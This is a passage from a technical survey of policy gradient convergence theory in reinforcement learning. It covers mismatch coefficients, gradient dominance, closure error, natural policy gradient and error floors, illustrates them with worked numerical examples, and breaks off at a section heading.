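In the degree-two case, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. In the degree-one case, the $1/T$ bound grows with the square of that factor.

The constants of the one-step objective are often easy to find. For a complete class with a separate probability for each state and action, the objective is linear, so $c=1$ and $\mu=0$. For threshold rules in the asset-selling problem, Bhandari and Russo show that $\mu=0$ and $c$ is the ratio of the highest to the lowest density of offers. Uniform offers give $c=1$. If offers near some price are fifty times rarer than offers near another, $c$ is 50. If there is a gap between low and high offers, the ratio is infinite,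 which is consistent with the fact that such a gap can produce a bad stationary point.

### Bounds on the mismatch coefficient

The definition of $\kappa$ refers to every policy in the class, so it is hard to use directly. Bhandari and Russo bound it by a density ratio that involves only one optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\kappa\le\max_s\frac{\eta_{\pi^*}(s)}{\rho(s)}.$$

By the performance difference lemma, the excess per-period cost of any policy $\pi$ is at most $\sum_s\eta_{\pi^*}(s)G_\pi(s)$. Because $\kappa$ is the largest ratio $\eta_{\pi^*}(s)/\rho(s)$, each weight $\eta_{\pi^*}(s)$ is at most $\kappa\rho(s)$, so the excess cost is at most $\kappa\sum_s\rho(s)G_\pi(s)$. Each $\eta_{\pi^*}(s)$ is a share of time and cannot exceed 1, so $\kappa$ is at most $1/\min_s\rho(s)$.

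In the two-state problem with $\gamma=0.8$ and 40% of runs starting on the right, the optimal policy always goes right. It is in the left state only in the first period of the 60% of runs that start there, so its occupancy measure is $0.2\times0.6=0.12$ on the left and 0.88 on the right:

| State | Share of time under the optimal policy | Starting probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
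| Right | 0.88 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Hence $\kappa\le2.2$, slightly better than the bound of $1/0.4=2.5$ from the smallest starting probability. With separate parameters for the two states, the per-period cost is gradient dominated with constant $2.2/0.2=11$. At the always-left policy, the excess cost is 0.84 and the largest first-order reduction is 0.096, from going right in the right state. The constant must therefore be at least $0.84/0.096=8.75$, which is not far below 11.

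The bound of 2.2 also holds for the class with one shared parameter, because the density ratio does not depend on the policy class. Coverage therefore does not create the trap. This class is not closed, so Theorem 2 does not apply to it.

If a fraction $m$ of runs starts on the right, the ratio for the right state is $0.2+0.8/m$. This is about 80 when $m$ is 1%, and it grows without bound as $m$ tends to zero.

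### A chain with an unvisited far end

Bhandari and Russo's chain example shows what happens at that limit. The agent can move one step left or right along a row of $N$ states. Each period costs 1 in the leftmost state, 0 in the rightmost and 2 in every state between them. Every run starts at the left end. The policy has a separate probability of going right in each state, so the class is complete and closed under policy improvement.

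Take five states and $\gamma=0.9$. Always going left means staying in the first state at a total cost of 10. Always going right costs

$$1+0.9\times2+0.81\times2+0.729\times2\approx5.88$$

and is optimal. But the gradient at the always-left policy gives no sign of this. A single move right from the first state leads to a period that costs 2, followed by a return, and raises the total cost to $1+0.9\times(2+0.9\times10)=10.9$. The policy never visits the other four states, so their components of the gradient are zero. Always going left is therefore a stationary point. It is also a local minimum, because any run that leaves the first state under a nearby policy almost certainly turns back before it reaches the free state.

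Starting some runs in every state removes the trap. Under the always-left policy, going right is the better single move in the last two states, by 0.41 and 1.14. Once the policy goes right in both, the cost-to-go from the fourth state falls from 12.7 to 2, which makes going right better in the third state too. Going right then becomes better in the second state, and then in the first.

A randomised policy doesn't solve the problem if all runs start on the left. If the policy goes right a quarter of the time, the expected time to reach the far end grows like $3^N$. Agarwal and colleagues proved that the gradient is then nonzero but can be exponentially small in the length of the chain.

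The mismatch coefficient covers both extremes:

| Problem | Starting distribution | Bound on $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| Five-state chain, $\gamma=0.9$ | leftmost state only | none ($\kappa$ is infinite) |
| Five-state chain, $\gamma=0.9$ | 96% leftmost, 1% in each other state | 66 |
| Five-state chain, $\gamma=0.9$ | uniform | 4.1 |
| Selling an asset | long-run distribution of contexts and offers | 1 |
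| One-dimensional control, $\gamma=0.8$ | any nonzero deviation | 0.24 |

The last two rows rely on special structure. In the asset problem, the seller cannot influence the context, so simulating the market without ever selling produces the context's long-run distribution. Suppose runs start from that distribution, and let $D$ be the average gap between a policy's cost-to-go and the optimum. One step of dynamic programming shrinks this gap to at most $\gamma D$, because another period of waiting leaves the distribution of contexts unchanged. The average one-step gain is therefore at least $(1-\gamma)D$, so $\kappa\le1$. This also answers Stachurski and colleagues' objection that coverage conditions depend on the unknown optimal policy, but only for problems like this one.

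For linear quadratic control, Bhandari and Russo use the fact that every cost-to-go is quadratic. Their bound is

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma\|A+B\theta^*\|^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the optimal linear policy and the last fraction compares how widely the starting states spread in their most and least varied directions. In one dimension that fraction is 1. The optimal policy in the earlier example leaves about 0.446 of the deviation after each period, which gives $0.2/(1-0.8\times0.446^2)\approx0.24$.

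Where such structure is missing, the obvious remedy is a broad starting distribution. But if the class contains no optimal policy, broadening the distribution can also change which policy in the class is best, as it does for the cyclist who never checks the tyre.

### Slow convergence with softmax scores

The problems on which Li and colleagues show exponentially slow convergence have complete policy classes and moderate mismatch coefficients. They don't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem requires the one-step objective to be gradient dominated in the parameters that the algorithm adjusts. That objective is linear in the action probabilities, but when the parameters are softmax scores, it is not gradient dominated with any fixed constants.

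A single score $\phi$ is enough to show this. Let the probability of the better action be $\theta=1/(1+e^{-\phi})$, and let the cost be $1-\theta$. The slope with respect to $\phi$ has size $\theta(1-\theta)$, so degree-two dominance would require

$$1-\theta\le C\,\theta^2(1-\theta)^2$$

for some fixed $C$. As $\theta$ tends to zero, the left side tends to 1 and the right side to zero. The required $C$ is already above 10,000 at $\theta=0.01$.

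Li and colleagues think their result suggests that faster convergence needs either a different update rule or regularisation, which means adding a penalty to the cost. One alternative update is the *natural policy gradient*, which measures the size of a step by the change in the policy instead of the change in the parameters. On a complete class, it subtracts a multiple of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ from each score, without the factors $\eta_\pi(s)$ and $\pi(a\mid s)$ that make ordinary softmax gradients vanish.

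Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, prove that this method converges geometrically from every state, with no dependence on a starting distribution or mismatch coefficient. With $\gamma=0.9$ and step sizes that double at each iteration, their error bound shrinks by 5% per iteration. However, the analysis assumes exact Q-functions in all states. If they have to be estimated from simulated runs, those runs must still reach those states.

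### Variational gradient dominance

Theorem 2 requires closure, which restricted classes often lack. Sherman and colleagues therefore assume a form of gradient dominance directly. A policy class $\Pi$ satisfies *variational gradient dominance* if there are constants $C$ and $\varepsilon$ such that every policy $\pi$ in the class satisfies

$$\ell(\pi)-\min_{\Pi}\ell\;\le\;C\max_{\tilde\pi\in\Pi}\langle\nabla\ell(\pi),\,\pi-\tilde\pi\rangle+\varepsilon.$$

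The gradient is with respect to the action probabilities. (Sherman and colleagues use total costs, which changes $\varepsilon$ but not $C$.) When $\varepsilon=0$, the condition is degree-one gradient dominance over the class, which excludes bad stationary points. The comparison is with the best policy in the class, so the condition can hold even if no policy in the class is optimal overall.

Closure implies the condition, by almost the same argument as in the proof of Theorem 2. The derivative of the per-period cost with respect to $\pi(a\mid s)$ is $\eta_\pi(s)Q_\pi(s,a)$. If the class contains the improved policy $\pi^+$, then

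$$\langle\nabla\ell(\pi),\pi-\pi^+\rangle=\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)G_\pi(s).$$

The excess cost is at most $C$ times this sum, where $C$ is the density ratio divided by $1-\gamma$, so the condition holds with $\varepsilon=0$. Sherman and colleagues extend the argument to classes that contain only an approximate improvement, which makes $\varepsilon$ positive.

The converse fails in an example with a central state and two side states, where the policy must use the same probability $\alpha$ in every state. The cost is convex in $\alpha$, so the condition holds with $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=0$, although the class is neither closed nor realisable. Policy iteration restricted to this class doesn't converge, because the one-step objective is lowest at $\alpha=0$ when the current $\alpha$ is above 1/2 and at $\alpha=1$ when it is below. With $\gamma=0.8$, the algorithm alternates forever between $\alpha=0$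 and $\alpha=1$, which both cost 2.22 from the central state, while small gradient steps approach $\alpha=1/2$, which costs 1.11.

The modified two-state problem is another example, with $C\approx23$, and there the cost is not even convex.

Sherman and colleagues' convergence theorem also requires a convex class, one that contains every mixture of its policies. This requirement excludes threshold rules and most classes of *log-linear* policies, which are softmax policies whose action scores are linear in a fixed set of features. Suppose there are two actions. The first has score $w$ in one state and $2w$ in another, and the second always has score zero. At $w=0$ both actions are equally likely in each state, and for very large $w$ the policy almost always takes the first action. An equal mixture of these two policies takes the first action about three quarters of the time in both states,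 at odds of about 3 to 1. But every policy in this class has odds in the second state that are the square of those in the first, so odds of 3 to 1 in the first state would require 9 to 1 in the second, and the mixture is therefore outside the class. The state-blind policies in the examples above meet the requirement, because a mixture of two state-blind policies is also state-blind.

The theorem covers *policy mirror descent*, a template that many modern methods roughly follow. At each iteration the algorithm minimises the one-step objective plus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, with both terms weighted by the current occupancy measure. If the Q-functions and the minimisation are exact and $\varepsilon=0$, the bound on the excess cost after $K$ iterations is of order $K^{-2/3}$ with a squared-distance penalty and $K^{-2/7}$ with an entropy-based one. Reducing the bound tenfold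 therefore takes about 32 times as many iterations in the first case and over 3,000 times as many in the second.

These rates are slower than the $1/T$ rate for ordinary gradient descent, but the bounds do not depend on the number of states. That dependence arises in ordinary gradient descent because the distance between two policies can grow with the number of states in which they differ. Weighting the distance by the occupancy measure removes the dependence, but it requires each policy to explore by taking a uniformly random action with a small probability $\epsilon$. The largest safe step size is then proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, which leaves an error of order $1/(\sqrt\epsilon\,K)$, and the exploration adds an error of order $\epsilon$. With the squared-distance penalty, setting $\epsilon=K^{-2/3}$ balances the two errors and gives the stated rate.

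Switching to mirror descent does not remove Bhandari and Russo's trap. Sherman and colleagues show that with a squared-distance penalty, mirror descent on the two-state problem is gradient descent with a rescaled step size.

### Can variational gradient dominance be checked?

For convex classes, the condition is weaker than closure, but unless there is a limit on $C$, it amounts to assuming its conclusion, that no bad stationary points exist. Take a finite problem and a closed convex class with no bad stationary points, and choose any $\varepsilon>0$. Among the policies whose excess cost is at least $\varepsilon$, the predicted reduction $\max_{\tilde\pi}\langle\nabla\ell(\pi),\pi-\tilde\pi\rangle$ is continuous and never zero. It therefore has a positive minimum, and some large enough $C$ satisfies the inequality. Conversely, if some $C$ works for every $\varepsilon>0$, with $C$ allowed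 to depend on $\varepsilon$, then the excess cost of a stationary point is below every positive number, so it is zero.

Its useful content is thus the size of $C$, which can change abruptly with the details of the problem. In the two-state problem with a shared parameter, it depends on the cost of staying left:

| Cost of staying left | Slope at $\theta=0$ | Smallest $C$ with $\varepsilon=0$ |
|---|---|---|
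| 1.95 | −0.074 | 23 |
| 1.91 | −0.005 | about 320 |
| 1.90 | +0.012 | none: always going left is a trap |

All three rows have the same policy class, optimal policy and starting distribution, so a programmer who knew only those could not tell the cases apart.

Measurements during training aren't enough to bound the excess cost either. One can estimate the predicted reduction at the current policy from simulated runs, but turning it into a bound requires $C$, and finding $C$ directly requires the cost of the best policy in the class. Closure is more restrictive, but for linear control and threshold rules one can prove it in advance. Sherman and colleagues acknowledge that their condition combines an assumption about exploration with one about the shape of the cost, and they leave open whether another algorithm could do without it.

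### Entropy-regularised policies with continuous actions

Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, replace the assumption about the cost surface with assumptions about the features of the policy. They study log-linear policies for problems whose states and actions may be continuous. The policy has density proportional to $\exp\langle\theta,g(s,a)\rangle$ relative to a fixed reference distribution over actions, where $g(s,a)$ is a vector of features. Each period's cost includes a penalty of strength $\tau$ for departing from the reference distribution.

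Their main assumption is that the Q-function of every softmax policy, including those outside the log-linear class, is linear in the features apart from a term that depends only on the state:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=-\tau\big[\langle\theta^+,g(s,a)\rangle+b(s)\big].$$

The vector $\theta^+$ and the function $b$ may vary with the policy. Since adding the same amount to every action's score does not change a softmax policy, $\theta^+$ gives exactly the policy that minimises the penalised one-step cost in every state. The assumption is therefore a form of closure. It fails in the two-state problem with a shared parameter. Because the features are identical in both states, the assumption would require the difference in Q-value between going right and going left to be the same in both, but the two differences are always 3 apart.

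In per-period terms, the gradient is then

$$\nabla\ell(\theta)=\tau F_\theta\,(\theta-\theta^+),$$

where $F_\theta$ is the covariance matrix of the features under the policy's action distribution, averaged over the occupancy measure. The formula has the same structure as Fazel and colleagues' gradient for linear control. If $F_\theta$ is invertible, the gradient is zero only when the policy is its own improvement.

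This leads to degree-two gradient dominance, but with a constant that depends on $\theta$. As a policy concentrates on a few actions, its features vary less, and the smallest eigenvalue of $F_\theta$ can approach zero. A convergence rate therefore requires the parameters to stay bounded during training. Gradient descent never raises the penalised cost, and the ordinary costs are bounded, so the penalty stays bounded. If the penalty tends to infinity whenever the parameters do, the parameters must also stay bounded.

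The feature condition guarantees this by requiring that, in every state and for every nonzero vector $u$, the actions that maximise $\langle u,g(s,a)\rangle$ have probability zero under the reference distribution. As the parameters grow in the direction $u$, the policy concentrates on those actions, which makes the penalty infinite. Under both assumptions, the excess penalised cost decays exponentially in the continuous-time limit of gradient descent, at a rate that depends on the initial parameters.

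Sine and cosine features with suitable frequencies satisfy the condition. Bernstein polynomials satisfy a modified version for nonnegative features that sum to 1. Hat functions, which are tent-shaped, can fail even the modified version. With actions between 0 and 1 and four evenly spaced hat functions, parameters proportional to $(-1,1,1,-1)$ give the same highest score to every action in the middle third. As the parameters grow, the policy approaches a uniform choice from that third, and its divergence from the uniform reference distribution approaches only $\ln3\approx1.1$. The proof then no longer shows that the parameters stay bounded, although gradient descent might still converge.

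The condition also fails whenever the action set is finite and the reference distribution gives every action positive probability, because the highest-scoring action then has positive probability. Earlier work had used a different argument to establish exponential convergence under an entropy penalty for finite problems with a separate score for each state and action.

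## Error bounds when closure holds only approximately

Theorem 1 gives no guarantee if the class lacks an improved policy, even when it contains a policy that is almost as good for one step. Theorem 5 of Bhandari and Russo covers this case by bounding the excess cost of any stationary point in terms of the one-step shortfall.

### Theorem 5 and its proof

The *closure error* of a policy class is the smallest $\varepsilon\ge0$ for which every policy $\pi=\pi_\theta$ in the class satisfies

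$$\min_{\theta'}\mathcal B(\theta'\mid\theta)\;\le\;\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)\min_aQ_\pi(s,a)+\varepsilon.$$

The left side is the lowest one-step cost that a policy in the class can achieve. The sum on the right is the lowest one-step cost when the action can be chosen freely in each state. Each state is weighted by how often the current policy visits it, so a bad choice in a rarely visited state adds little to the error. Bhandari and Russo call $\varepsilon$ the "inherent Bellman error" of the class.

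Theorem 5 keeps two premises of Theorem 1: differentiability, and a one-step objective whose stationary points are all global minima. In place of closure, it assumes a closure error of $\varepsilon$. Every stationary point then satisfies

$$\ell(\pi)-\ell(\pi^*)\le\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\kappa$ is the mismatch coefficient.

The proof changes one step of the earlier argument. As before, a stationary point minimises the one-step objective over the class, so the minimum is $\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)J_\pi(s)$. Substituting this into the definition of closure error gives

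$$\sum_s\eta_\pi(s)\,G_\pi(s)\le\varepsilon,$$

where $G_\pi(s)$ is the one-step gain. Under exact closure the right side was zero. By the inequalities in the proof of Theorem 2, the excess cost of any policy is at most $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ times this average gain, which gives the bound.

The argument uses the closure error only at the stationary point. If that error is smaller than the largest closure error in the class, using it gives a valid and tighter bound.

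### The bound in the two-state problem

In the two-state problem with $\gamma=0.8$ and 40% of runs starting on the right, the shortfall at the always-left policy is 0.096. The mismatch coefficient is at most 2.2, so the pointwise bound is $2.2\times5\times0.096=1.056$. The true excess cost is 0.84.

The difference of 0.216 comes from the left state. The bound uses the best one-step action in each state, which in the left state is to stay. The optimal policy moves right from that state, at a one-step loss of 1.8, and spends 0.12 of its discounted time there. Subtracting $0.12\times1.8=0.216$ from 1.056 gives exactly 0.84.

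The theorem itself uses the largest shortfall over the whole class. For $\theta$ below 0.75 the shortfall is

$$\min\big\{(0.08+0.8\,\theta)(1.2+2.4\,\theta),\;(0.92-0.8\,\theta)(1.8-2.4\,\theta)\big\}.$$

The first expression is the loss from going left in the right state, and the second is the loss from going right in the left state. A policy that treats both states alike must incur one of these losses.

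| $\theta$ | Shortfall | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.97 |
| 0.325 | 0.673 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.312 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.66 |

The closure error is therefore 0.673, reached at the peak of the cost curve, and the bound is $2.2\times5\times0.673\approx7.4$. No period in this problem costs more than 2, so the bound is useless here. A small closure error would have ruled out the trap, but an error of 0.673 gives no information about where gradient descent stops.

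Even the pointwise shortfall cannot be used to distinguish a trap from an unavoidable loss, because the theorem compares the stationary point with the best of all policies. In the example of the cyclist who never checks the tyre, gradient descent from a firm start finds the best-in-class policy, which pumps with probability 0.08. The shortfall there is 0.65, almost seven times that of the always-left policy, but the excess cost is only 0.31, and no policy in the class could avoid it. In the two-state problem, another policy in the class would avoid the whole excess of 0.84.

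### Scherrer and Geist on convex classes

Bruno Scherrer and Matthieu Geist had already proved a bound of this kind in *Local Policy Search in a Convex Space* (2014). An earlier version, *Policy Search* (2013), has the subtitle "Any Local Optimum Enjoys a Global Performance Guarantee". The two-state trap is consistent with this guarantee because the guarantee includes an error term for the policy class, which is large in that example.

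The analysis requires a convex policy class. In such a class one can adjust the action probabilities directly, and the one-step objective is linear in them, so the premise about its stationary points holds automatically. The same reasoning covers approximately stationary points, which matters in practice because a real run stops after finitely many steps. If no move within the class lowers the cost by more than $\delta$ to first order, the average one-step gain is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$, and the excess cost is at most $\kappa(\varepsilon+\delta)/(1-\gamma)$.

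Bhandari and Russo extend the guarantee to classes that are not convex, such as threshold rules, and to deterministic policies with infinitely many actions, but this requires checking the one-step objective separately. For a neural network, a small closure error isn't enough for the guarantee if training on the one-step problem can stop at a suboptimal point.

Adding all mixtures of a class's policies makes the class convex, which is roughly what conservative policy iteration does. But the algorithm must then store one more policy at every iteration. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is why programmers rarely use such methods, and they instead analyse natural policy gradient, which keeps a fixed number of parameters.

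### Natural policy gradient as regression

On a complete policy class, natural policy gradient subtracts a multiple of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ from each score. A log-linear policy, whose scores are $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$ for a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, usually can't do this exactly. It can only subtract a multiple of the linear function of the features closest to $Q_\pi$.

Agarwal and colleagues study an algorithm that does this by least squares. At iteration $t$ it finds the weights

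$$w_t=\arg\min_w\ \mathbb E\big[(Q_{\pi_t}(s,a)-w\cdot\phi(s,a))^2\big],$$

averaging over the states and actions that the current policy produces, then sets $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha w_t$. They call this version Q-NPG. Standard natural policy gradient first subtracts the policy's average in each state from both the Q-values and the features.

The fit can be wrong in several ways:

- *Estimation error* is the extra squared error that comes from fitting the weights to a limited sample.
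- *Approximation error* is the mean squared error of the best possible weights, measured on the states and actions of the current policy.
- *Transfer error* is the mean squared error of those same weights on the states that a comparison policy visits, with all actions weighted equally.

The comparison policy $\pi^\circ$ can be any policy, inside or outside the class. Let $A$ be the number of actions, and let $B$ and $W$ bound the lengths of the feature and weight vectors. If the regression is exact and the transfer error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}$ throughout, the best policy found in $T$ iterations satisfies

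$$\min_{t<T}\ell(\pi_t)-\ell(\pi^\circ)\;\le\;BW\sqrt{\frac{2\ln A}{T}}+2\sqrt{A\,\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}.$$

(Agarwal and colleagues bound the total reward, which multiplies both terms by $1/(1-\gamma)$.) The first term vanishes as the number of iterations grows. The second is an error floor that the bound never falls below, however long the algorithm runs.

The proof does not analyse stationary points. It tracks a distance $D_t$ from the comparison policy to the current one, namely the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities, averaged over the comparison policy's states. Each update satisfies

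$$D_t-D_{t+1}\;\ge\;\alpha\big[\ell(\pi_t)-\ell(\pi^\circ)\big]-\alpha e_t-\frac{\alpha^2B^2W^2}{2},$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the fitted costs, averaged over the comparison policy's states. If the current policy is much worse than the comparison policy and the fit is accurate, the update must therefore bring the two closer together. The distance cannot fall below zero, and it is at most $\ln A$ if every action starts out equally likely. Adding up the $T$ inequalities bounds the average excess cost, and a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt T$ gives the rate above. The root of the transfer error appears because the regression measures squared errors, whereas the proof needs ordinary ones.

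### Why fitting the current policy's data isn't enough

The two-state trap shows the difference between approximation and transfer error. Suppose the features record only which action the policy takes, so that both states share the same scores. As $\theta$ tends to zero, the regression gives these values:

| State | Action | Q-value | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | go left | 5.0 | 5.08 |
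| Left | go right | 6.8 | 6.64 |
| Right | go left | 6.0 | 5.08 |
| Right | go right | 4.8 | 6.64 |

The fit is close in the left state, where the current policy spends 92% of its discounted time, so the approximation error on that policy's own data is only 0.07. The optimal policy spends 88% of its time in the right state, where the fitted values are higher for the wrong action. The transfer error, measured there with both actions weighted equally, is 1.86.

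The fitted value of going right exceeds that of going left by 1.56, which is the slope of the cost curve at $\theta=0$. The update therefore lowers the score for going right, and natural policy gradient reaches the same poor local optimum as ordinary gradient descent. The error floor is $2\sqrt{2\times1.86}\approx3.9$, which again exceeds the maximum cost per period.

Agarwal and colleagues also bound the transfer error by the approximation error multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and a density ratio. The ratio compares the distribution of states and actions used to measure transfer error with the distribution from which runs start. For this bound, runs must begin with a varied first action as well as a varied first state. Otherwise, if a policy almost never goes right, the estimated cost of going right could be badly wrong with hardly any effect on the approximation error.

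Estimation error is easier to control. It contributes $2\sqrt{A\,\omega\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}/(1-\gamma)}$ to the per-period bound, where $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the extra squared error from sampling and $\omega$ measures how well the starting distribution covers the directions of the feature vectors. With $d$ features, a starting distribution that makes $\omega$ at most $d$ always exists and can be constructed from the features alone. A density ratio has no such guarantee, because a starting distribution that keeps it small depends on which states the comparison policy visits.

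In Agarwal and colleagues' sample-based algorithm, the contribution of estimation error shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of regression steps per iteration. More simulation can therefore make this contribution arbitrarily small, but it doesn't remove the error that remains when the features cannot represent the Q-function at the state-action pairs that matter.

The transfer error is zero for a complete class with a separate score for every state and action, and for "linear" decision processes, whose costs and transition probabilities are linear in the features. In both cases the features can represent the Q-function of every policy exactly. In other cases, because the comparison policy can be chosen freely, the algorithm can still perform comparably to any policy whose states the regression fits well, even if it cannot match the optimal one.

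### Merged states and the discount factor

Theorem 5 and the density-ratio version of Agarwal and colleagues' bound weaken as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For merged states, *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) proves a bound on the per-period cost that doesn't weaken in this way.

Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the Q-values of the same action in two states of one merged group, under any policy in the class. If every group has positive starting probability, each stationary point satisfies

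$$\ell(\pi)-\ell(\pi^*)\le2\Delta.$$

(The paper's abstract gives the bound as $\Delta$, but the theorem has the factor of two.)

Suppose a stationary policy uses action $a$ in some group. The parameters for that group affect no other group, so $a$ must have the lowest occupancy-weighted average Q-value over the group. For any other action $b$, the Q-value of $a$ is therefore no higher than that of $b$ in at least one state of the group. Each action's Q-value varies by at most $\Delta$ within the group, so the Q-value of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ by at most $2\Delta$ anywhere in the group. The one-step gain is therefore at most $2\Delta$ in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the excess cost is at most the average gain over the states that the optimal policy visits, which is also at most $2\Delta$.

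Theorem 5 bounds the gain only on average over the current policy's states, so it needs the factor $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ to convert that average to one over the optimal policy's states. Russo's bound holds in every state and does not need this conversion. Applied to merged states, Bhandari and Russo's approach gives a bound of $\kappa\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.

The policy class in the two-state problem merges both states into one group. Going left costs 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, going right costs 2 and 0, respectively, and the next state depends only on the action. Hence $\Delta=2$ and Russo's bound is 4 for every discount factor. Theorem 5 gives 7.4 at $\gamma=0.8$ and about 166 at $\gamma=0.99$, while the true excess cost rises only from 0.84 to 0.99. Russo's bound is much tighter for long horizons, but it does not rule out the trap, because the two states are too different to merge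 safely.

### Policy gradient and approximate policy iteration

Russo uses the bound to compare policy gradient with *approximate policy iteration*, a classical algorithm that fits a Q-function to the current policy and then switches fully to the actions with the highest fitted values. When states are merged into groups, the fitted Q-function has one value for each group and action. The two methods can represent the same deterministic policies, so any difference in their results comes from how they search.

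In Russo's main example, an agent stands at one of 100 positions in a row. It can move one place towards position 1 at no cost, or stay where it is. Staying at position 1 is free, and staying at position $s\ge2$ costs

$$c\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{s-2}).$$

Each position has an ordinary version and a low-cost version, in which staying costs $2c$ less. Every action leads to an ordinary version, so the agent can be in a low-cost version only at the start of a run. The programmer merges the two versions of each position, which makes $\Delta=2c$. The optimal plan from any ordinary state is to keep moving.

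Approximate policy iteration gives both versions equal weight when it fits the Q-function, so it underestimates the cost of staying in an ordinary state by $c$. Suppose the current policy always moves. Staying at position 2 for one period actually costs $c$, but the estimate is zero, which ties with moving. Russo breaks ties in favour of staying (a tiny change in the costs would have the same effect), so the next policy stays at position 2 for ever.

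The error then spreads. From position 3, the current policy moves to position 2 and stays there forever, incurring a cost each period. Waiting one period at position 3 before moving would add only $c$ to the cost, and the fitted Q-function again does not capture this difference. The next policy therefore stays at position 3 and goes back to moving at position 2. The policy after that stays at positions 2 and 4, the next at 3 and 5, and so on outwards. Eventually the algorithm alternates between two policies, each of which moves at most once from a distant position before staying forever.

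Russo simulated this problem with $\gamma=0.99$ and $\Delta=1$. Approximate policy iteration found an optimal policy at its second iteration and then got steadily worse until it settled into the cycle. From the farthest position, the two policies in the cycle cost about 31 per period. Policy gradient with small steps converged to the optimum, although the theorem only guaranteed an excess cost of at most 2.

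For long enough chains, Russo proves that approximate policy iteration can have a lasting per-period loss of at least

$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{4(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ this is almost $25\Delta$, compared with at most $2\Delta$ for any stationary point of policy gradient. Dependence on the horizon is therefore a weakness of approximate policy iteration itself in this setting, and a tighter proof would not remove it.

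Approximate policy iteration can fail even without the equal weighting of the two versions. In a second example, Russo weights states by how often the current policy visits them, and the algorithm still cycles between bad policies. Switching fully to a new policy changes which states matter, so weights based on the old policy quickly become misleading.

Russo proves that approximate policy iteration becomes identical to a form of policy gradient if it both uses the current policy's weights and moves only a fraction of the way to the new policy each time. The approximate Q-function then gives the exact slope of the long-run cost in every direction the policy class allows, even where its individual values are wrong.

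This is consistent with the applied studies Russo cites on Tetris, ambulance redeployment and battery storage, where direct search over policies eventually outperformed approximate dynamic programming. In most of these studies, both methods derived their policies from the same kind of approximate value function, so the improvement came from choosing its parameters for long-run performance instead of accuracy.

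The proof of the $2\Delta$ bound depends on merged states. With general linear features, changing the policy in one region also changes it elsewhere, which may be why other bounds depend on the starting distribution. Russo suggests that neural networks behave partly like merged states and partly like linear models.

### Neural policies

The clearest guarantees for neural policies concern networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. In *Neural Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Lingxiao Wang and colleagues study two-layer networks with very many hidden units. If training moves the parameters a fixed total distance, a typical unit's weights move less as the number of units grows. The network's output is then nearly linear in the parameters, and its gradient at the random starting point serves as a fixed set of features.

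In this regime, Wang and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient converges to a globally optimal policy. They also bound the optimality gap of ordinary policy gradient's stationary points by how well the networks can represent the relevant functions. Bhandari and Russo point out that such networks essentially behave like kernel methods, which are linear models with a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. These results therefore have little bearing on networks that learn new features during training.

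Agarwal and colleagues allow the features to change. For a general differentiable policy, their algorithm subtracts the policy's average Q-value in each state from the Q-values there, then fits the differences with a linear combination of the derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The per-period error floor is $\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{tr}}}$, with transfer error now measured on the comparison policy's actions. The derivatives of $\log\pi_\theta$ must not change too quickly with the parameters. Networks with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs, violate this condition because their derivatives jump.

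*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) improves the convergence rates but leaves the error floor in place. It studies mirror descent with an approximate *critic*, the part of an algorithm that estimates the Q-function. There are finitely many states, and the goal is to minimise the undiscounted long-run average cost. The analysis assumes that, under every policy, the system eventually gets from any state to any other and does not revisit states in a fixed cycle.

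Suppose an optimal policy visits any state at most $\chi>1$ times as often as the current policy does. If the step size grows by a factor of at least $\chi/(\chi-1)$ per iteration, the excess cost approaches a floor, and the gap above that floor shrinks by a factor of $1-1/\chi$ per iteration. If the critic's error never exceeds $\delta$, the floor is at most $2(\chi+1)\delta$. For example, with $\chi=10$ and $\delta=0.01$, the floor is at most 0.22 and the gap shrinks by 10% per iteration.

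Arda and Eryilmaz prove that such rapidly growing steps do not raise the floor, because the step size controls only how firmly the policy commits to the critic's current estimates. Larger steps do not lower the floor either. Their theorems cover critics with a separate value for each state and action and critics that are linear in fixed features, but not neural critics.

*Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (Hernandez, Qing and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of similar form for parametrised policies in continuous time, where the system follows a stochastic differential equation and the objective includes an entropy bonus. Under the paper's regularity assumptions, the error decays geometrically until it reaches a neighbourhood whose size depends on the critic's error and the error in expressing the policy update through the available parameters. The second error is a counterpart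 of the regression error in natural policy gradient. The experiments use a linear quadratic problem and a wheeled robot.

All these bounds for approximate methods have an error floor unless the relevant approximation error vanishes. The $\varepsilon$ in Sherman and colleagues' variational gradient dominance has the same effect, since it allows a stationary point to be up to $\varepsilon$ worse than the best policy in the class.

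### Measuring closure error in large networks

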